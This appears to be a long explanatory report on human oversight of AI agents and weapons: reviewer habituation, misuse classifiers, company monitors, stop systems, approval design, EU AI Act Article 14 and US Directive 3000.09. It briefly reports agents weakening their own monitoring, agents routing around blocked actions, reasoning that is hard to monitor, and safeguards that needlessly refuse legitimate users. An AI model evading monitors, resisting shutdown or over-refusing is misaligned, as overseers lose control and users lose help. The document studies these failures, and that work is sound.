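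*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern in more than 11,000 human reviews of agents' finished code, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Some of that could be justified trust if the agents' code improved over the same period. To separate trust from inattention, someone has to plant errors and count how many the reviewers find.

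### Safeguards that watch the user

A misuse safeguard checks what a person asks for. It can refuse the request or send it to a weaker model, as Anthropic's safeguards did with some requests when the company launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Rerouting a request is milder than refusing it, because a harmless user still gets an answer.

Anthropic also runs classifiers that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons, and it pays outsiders who find ways past them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company has also built an automated system to attack its own safeguards, and that in October 2026 it met its goal of finding at least as much as all the outside participants could together. This kind of testing measures misuse that the safeguards miss, but not how often they turn away people with legitimate requests.

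A small error rate can still affect many users. If a safeguard wrongly stopped 1 in 1,000 harmless requests, someone who made 50 requests a day would encounter a mistake about every three weeks. Toxicologists and security engineers would probably be wrongly stopped far more often than novelists, because they regularly write about dangerous subjects. When the action classifier blocks an agent needlessly, the agent usually finds another route and the user may not notice. A user whose question is refused has to rephrase it, appeal or go without an answer.

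The other drawback is the loss of privacy. To check requests, a safeguard has to process everyone's messages, including medical questions, unpublished work and company secrets. Developers can limit the intrusion by having software read the messages and giving staff only summaries. Anthropic used a privacy-preserving tool for its February study and left out groups of activity with too few customers or actions. But having less information also limits what a developer can check. Anthropic could see so little of its customers' systems that it couldn't tell whether the financial trades its agents placed were real.

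These drawbacks are easiest to justify when one missed request could contribute to many deaths. They are much harder to justify for ordinary rudeness or bad advice, where a needless refusal may do as much harm as the answer would have.

### Monitors inside AI companies

AI companies also monitor the agents that their own staff use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action before it takes effect. A review the next morning can uncover a pattern and lead to a repair, but it can't restore a deleted database.

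Automation makes such reviews possible on a scale that people couldn't manage. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of model activity, carried out after an earlier, smaller search missed a case. A first scan flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute per record, a person would need more than 75 working years to review them. The monitor was itself a Claude model, so the people responsible still had to decide how far to trust it.

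OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that when an agent works for hours or days, each step may look acceptable even if nobody would approve the outcome. The company therefore built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task rather than single actions. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the record and can let the agent continue if it was a false alarm.

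OpenAI tested this monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which its model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. Like Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the test is weak evidence about unfamiliar failures. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but in October 2026 it disclosed cases in which agents had weakened their own monitoring.

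Many monitors read what a model writes, including its written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that these monitors may catch less as models do more of their reasoning internally. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said written reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect a model's motives.

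Lindsey's team at Anthropic is working on an alternative that inspects the activity inside the model directly. The team's tools translate some of that activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them in production. The team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, but they are useful as an extra check because they may catch a problem that leaves no trace in the model's writing.

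An outside review was similarly guarded about Anthropic's safeguards as a whole. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the company's argument that there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of the safeguards or training. They also found Anthropic's report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

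This review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions. If anything, the veto makes the criticism more credible, because Anthropic let it through. But METR's reason for reassurance will stop applying as models improve, and the weaknesses in monitoring will remain unless someone fixes them.

### Stop orders

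A monitor that finds a problem needs a way to stop the agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the company's safeguards into three stages: research, use by its own staff, and public release. During research, the models run in sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate them from other systems. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, says that training takes place offline and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

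For other concerns, a person or a system has to decide to intervene. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks model jobs across the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of that decision. The figure doesn't include the time needed to notice the problem and decide to act. An agent that took one action every two seconds could take 17 more after the order. That delay would be acceptable for a long training job but too long to prevent a single destructive command, so a stop order can't replace a check before the action.

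OpenAI also designed Control Room to stop the models' output if Control Room itself fails. Engineers call this failing safe, and it suits software research because a halted experiment usually wastes only time and money. The same rule would be dangerous in an insulin pump, where a false alarm that suspends delivery can injure a sleeping patient. Even in software, an agent halted halfway through moving a company's records may leave them split between two systems, so designers also need a way to restore the earlier state.

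Control Room covers OpenAI's research jobs, not every agent that a customer runs. Customers depend on the controls each product offers, which vary widely. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and the one from Browser Use, gave users no way to be involved during a task, so even an attentive user could not interrupt them. Only five of the 30 offered a "watch mode" for following critical actions as they happened.

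*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft code on keeping people in control, which Microsoft intends to guide its models from 2027. The draft requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules to finish it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published it in September 2026, so there is no evidence of how well models follow it.

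A rule of this kind and an external switch protect against different failures. The switch works whether or not the model cooperates, but only on computers connected to it. Training a model to stop when told can work wherever the model runs, but it may not be reliable. A developer that relies on training alone depends on the cooperation of the model it may need to stop, so an external switch should come first for the most capable systems.

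### Whether step-by-step approval can last

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that approving individual actions becomes unworkable as tasks get longer. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) writes that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run at once. This resembles Waymo's staffing problem, except that an overloaded reviewer can also keep up by reading commands less carefully.

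OpenAI's objection would apply even with unlimited staff, because someone who approves 200 harmless-looking steps may never see their combined effect. Both companies would move routine checks to software. Anthropic would have people set the boundaries, such as which servers an agent may access, and OpenAI would call people in when its monitor detects that a task is going wrong.

Other researchers want to keep human approval and make it work better. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if people approve everything as a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than it does under the company's policy. It proposes measuring how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice harmless-looking errors planted by testers. The system would block the planted actions before they could do damage. If a bank found, for example,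 that its reviewers caught only 14% of planted errors, it would know that it couldn't rely on them.

Approvers may also make better decisions if they see a command's effects before allowing it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a method that first runs the command in a sandbox and reports its effects to the approver. In one test, a user asked an agent to run a deployment tool, and Claude Code's auto mode allowed it because the command was exactly what the user had requested. The tool also replaced a source file with a comment. The effects report showed this, which gave the approver a reason to block a command that looked harmless. In another test, a database update also deleted three tables, and the report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB.

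The reports had a median size of 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the full technical record, and approval by an automated approver took a median of 3.2 seconds. People would need longer, though they would have much more information than a line of code provides. A trial run can't reveal every effect, since some appear only on the live system.

A third proposal would adapt how often an agent asks for approval to each user. *Hedwig* (2026) is a coding agent that learns from a person's past approvals when to check in. In its evaluation, a simulated user who approved 95% of requests got fewer routine check-ins, although signs of serious risk still triggered one. But people who don't read the requests also approve nearly all of them. Claude Code's overall approval rate is 97%, already higher than the simulated user's. A system that treats approval as a sign of trust could therefore check in less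 often with users who aren't paying attention.

The two camps disagree more about routine actions than about dangerous ones. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. It also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of the plan rejections may reflect taste rather than safety concerns, but they show that people engage when asked about the direction of the work.

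The evidence favours asking people to approve only plans and irreversible actions, and leaving routine commands to software. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's February data, a person who approved only those would reach 50 prompts after about 6,250 actions. Each prompt would also be more likely to matter. But software would have to identify the irreversible actions, and the person would never see any it missed.

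## Laws that require human judgment: the EU AI Act and US weapons policy

Companies that make AI agents mostly decide for themselves which actions need a person's approval. In a few areas, governments require human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

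Neither Article 14 of the EU AI Act nor the US weapons directive requires a person to approve every action. Article 14 doesn't bind anyone until December 2027, and the directive is an internal policy that a senior official can largely waive. Both also rely on people being able to oversee these systems, which the evidence from test cars and software agents gives good reason to doubt.

### What Article 14 requires

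*High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes two ways an AI system can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. It may be part of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. Or it may serve a listed purpose in one of eight sensitive areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. The Act doesn't cover AI that is solely for military use.

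The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the provision as it stood in July 2026, lists what an overseer must be able to do. If the system is a program that ranks job applicants, the recruiter who oversees it must be able to:

- understand what the program can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
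- interpret the ranking correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the ranking in any particular case, or decide not to use the program;
- intervene while it runs, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

The maker can meet these requirements by building measures into the program, specifying measures for the employer to carry out, or both. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, employers and other organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter doesn't have that authority if their manager punishes every override, even if the program lets them override the ranking.

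The item on automation bias is the weakest of the five. It requires the maker to help overseers stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system, but awareness does little to reduce that tendency. Complacency, a related problem, affects even experts. A maker might satisfy the wording by adding a paragraph to the manual, without changing how overseers behave.

The requirement that a stop button leave the system in a safe state is sensible. A ranking program can simply be switched off, but halting an insulin pump can do harm, so the designer has to work out in advance what a safe state is.

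Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes recognising people by their faces or voices from a distance. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives an example outside policing, software that identifies public figures in media archives.

The word "separately" matters because two reviewers catch more errors when neither relies on the other's judgment. Suppose a system produces 100 false matches and each reviewer catches 70% of them. Two reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated would catch 91, because the second would find 21 of the 30 that the first missed. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and defers to it, the total stays at 70. Even reviewers in separate rooms may make the same mistake when the image is blurred or the wrong person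 looks very similar to the right one.

The rule also doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

### When the duties apply

High-risk systems in the eight sensitive areas must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The first group's deadline was originally 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers postponed it in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reports.

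The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national bodies to assess compliance. That is a fair reason for delay, since "effectively overseen" means little to an engineer without a standard for testing it. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published a guide that goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph, but it doesn't replace a standard test.

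Many systems may remain exempt even after the new dates. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces a rule under which most systems already on the market before those dates have to comply only if they later change. In the original Act, the change had to be a significant one in the system's design, and systems for public authorities had a separate, later deadline. A company could therefore sell a hiring program in November 2027 and not have to comply as long as it left the design unchanged.

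### Judgment without approval of each strike

The Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025) first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. The 2023 revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, keeps that definition almost unchanged and sorts weapons by who selects the target.

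| Category | Who selects the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects a target or group of targets, and the weapon attacks only those | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon selects, while an operator watches and can stop it | Required, except for some defences against incoming weapons and other objects |
| Other autonomous | The weapon selects, and nobody needs to watch | Required, except for non-lethal measures such as jamming equipment |

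In the senior review, top policy, military and technology or procurement officials examine a weapon before formal development begins and again before the forces receive it. They check, among other things, that its design allows for appropriate human judgment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive also requires realistic testing, operator training, and controls that trained operators can readily understand.

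The directive doesn't define what level of judgment is "appropriate". US officials left this vague deliberately because they didn't want a rule that a person must approve each strike. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to circle over a valley for 30 minutes and attack any air-defence radar that switches on. The commander has chosen the place, the time and the kind of target, which can satisfy the directive even though nobody approves the attack on a particular radar.

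US diplomats defended this position in UN talks by arguing that an operator can control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment, if he is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" that the machine recommends (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*).

Requiring a person to make the decision to fire does not always prevent a mistaken attack. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery near the Iraqi border classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. A British board of inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and to trust the system.

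But this shows only that people can approve without exercising real judgment, not that judgment exercised half an hour earlier is better. The commander in the example can't know that an ambulance will park beside the radar after 20 minutes, but an operator watching a video feed might see it.

### Direct control and control by design

Firlej and Taeihagh compared US policy on weapons with US policy on driverless cars and found two kinds of human control in both. Direct control is a person's ability to operate a system or override it while it runs. People exercise indirect control, or control by design, beforehand by testing the system, reviewing whether it is lawful, and setting limits on what it can do. Firlej and Taeihagh also include in indirect control the ethical rules that programmers give a machine for unavoidable accidents, although they found this idea little developed.

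The typology helps explain why both fields relied mainly on design in practice, despite their different policies on human control. In their 2018 guidance, federal transport officials stopped assuming that a car needs a human driver, while defence policy required human judgment. Yet car makers used safety drivers only as a temporary backup, and the military kept its power to break off an attack as a last resort.

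The 2013 classification leaves out control by design because it describes who directs and who watches a system while it is running. Yet some of the most effective safety measures in aviation and medicine are built into the design. The repaired 737 MAX switches MCAS off when its sensors disagree, whether or not a pilot has noticed a problem, and an insulin pump's dose cap works even while the patient is asleep.

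Direct control can also become a formality. Firlej and Taeihagh imagine two weapons that choose their own targets within limits set by a person. Nobody can override Weapon A's choice. An operator can veto Weapon B's choice, but only within a very short time. They ask whether Weapon B is really under human control. If an operator needs ten seconds to understand the screen but has only five to veto the choice, she has no more control over Weapon B than over Weapon A. Firlej and Taeihagh also find that the directive gave operators no specific guidance on when to use an override.

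Design can't prevent every failure. Engineers can't exhaustively test software that keeps learning from new data, because it may behave differently after the test. Legal reviewers of a new weapon check whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate. A weapon that passes this review can still hit the wrong building if someone uses it in an unsuitable place.

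The 2012 directive also let the deputy secretary of defense waive much of this in cases of "urgent military operational need", a term it left undefined. According to Firlej and Taeihagh, the waiver could cover both the testing requirements and the operator's power to break off an attack, leaving only the legal review binding. The 2023 version kept a waiver. Around that time, Breaking Defense reported an official statement that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Either no proposal had met the criteria or the department had waived the review for those that did.

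van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, make a similar division by time. With prior control, a person makes the moral decision before the situation arises, and has time to think it through. With real-time control, the person decides as events unfold, with fuller information but perhaps only seconds to use it. The longer the gap between decision and attack, the less reliable the information behind the decision becomes.

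The researchers' examples show a gradual shift from human to machine decisions. A guided torpedo carries out a choice that someone made on the ship that launched it. A naval mine that explodes when it detects a certain engine sound leaves more undecided, since no one knows in advance which ship will come. An unmanned vessel that attacks whatever its software classifies as a threat leaves the most to the machine. The researchers recommend that people decide as much as possible in advance and keep real-time control for late corrections. That seems right, provided the corrections can still reach the weapon.

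### Pressure to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the policy had never had a fixed revision schedule before. The 90-day deadline passed in early September, and the department does not appear to have published a new text.

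The order's stated aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to warn the department against shortening tests or reducing commanders' ability to exercise judgment. A reasonable counterargument is that a review process written for missiles may be too slow for software that changes every month. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

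Some senators want Congress, rather than the Pentagon, to set the main requirement. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would write policy on reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons into federal law. The Senate Armed Services Committee included such a framework in its draft of the annual defence bill in June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that people must be able to exercise ultimate responsibility for the use of force.

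Moving the phrase into law wouldn't make it more precise, but it would make it harder to change, since a president can change a directive with a memorandum while changing a law takes Congress. A separate provision, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires notification of waivers, which would at least make it harder to grant them quietly.

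International rules are further off. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority vote, voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 for further consultations in New York. The UN secretary-general has called for a binding treaty by 2026, but the Geneva talks had produced none before the convention's review conference in November of that year.

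### Whether people can do what the rules assume

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, such as those that assess defendants or benefit claims. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. They are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and they may override it when it is right.

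Green's second objection is that the policies can do harm, because the human check makes a flawed algorithm look safer than it is. An agency can adopt such an algorithm, point to the official who signs off on each result, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

Wilson and colleagues, drawing on Green, call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They argue that European law has rewarded it. Some protections in the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to put a person somewhere in the process. A proposed EU law on liability for AI, since withdrawn, also excluded systems in which a person played a role.

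The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines for the AI Act, involving a person has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. So an employer can't escape the rules for hiring software by having someone click "confirm". But the Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory or routine procedural work. A company might claim this exemption by describing a ranking as preparation for a recruiter's decision, even if the recruiter never looks below the top ten.

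Anthropic's test of people approving a coding agent's commands supports Green's argument about repetitive approvals. Participants could reject any command, so they had the override that Article 14 requires, but most approved the dangerous one.

People oversee machines better when they know something the machine doesn't and have few enough decisions to think about each one. Claude Code's users, for example, reject its plans far more often than its individual requests. Green's conclusion is therefore too broad if it means that people can't oversee machines at all. Article 14 allows for oversight designed around these conditions, because it requires oversight to suit the risks and context of use, but it doesn't require the maker to show that the oversight works.

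### What an enforceable duty adds

The best reply to Green is that Article 14 puts duties on organisations, which a regulator can enforce even when individual reviewers fail. An inspector can ask whether the screen showed the information a caseworker needed, whether she had the training and authority to disagree, and how many cases her employer gave her. The inspector doesn't have to prove that a tired caseworker should have spotted an error.

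Some of the evidence will already exist, because Article 26 requires organisations to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the logs show that a caseworker cleared 400 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, she had an average of 72 seconds for each. Organisations must also suspend a system and tell its maker and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Breaking these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

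If Uber had been required to give its overseers the necessary support, its decision to leave one unsupervised operator in each car could have been a violation even before the crash hurt anyone.

This is a good argument for the duty, but nobody has tested it. No authority can enforce Article 14 against a high-risk system before December 2027, and an organisation could meet a weak standard with a training certificate and a stop button that nobody uses. Green would go further by requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence for public review. The missing technical standards could partly do this by requiring organisations to plant known errors and report how many their overseers catch.

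The US directive is weaker on this point. It gives responsibilities to senior officials, but the department that has to follow the policy also writes it, interprets it and grants the waivers.

### More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision.

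One officer approving all thousand targets in 24 hours without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each target. Twenty officers sharing the work around the clock could have had about 29 minutes for each. The published figures don't include the number of approvers, so the pace alone doesn't show that anyone rushed. But meaningful approval at this pace needs a large staff, much as Waymo needs enough agents to handle a blackout.

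Planners may also have chosen many of the targets before the war. That would be prior control, with weeks to deliberate instead of seconds. But the information gets old, and an approver who sees only a summary on the day of the strike may have no way to tell that it is out of date.

One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek and other outlets, citing US officials, blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Amodei said he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

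The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so it is still unclear whether Maven proposed the school as a target, who approved the strike, what that person saw, and who received the warnings. Palantir's denial could be correct even if the system displayed the target, because software can accurately pass on a record years out of date. In that case, over-reliance on AI would be a failure by the people who used it and by those who decided how much checking each target needed.

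Directive 3000.09 would probably not have required a senior review of such a system. If a program recommends a target, a person approves it and an ordinary missile hits it, the person has selected the target and no autonomous weapon is involved. CSIS wants the directive's definition to treat the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Reviewers would then have to examine where the target data came from and how old it was, as well as who approved the strike.
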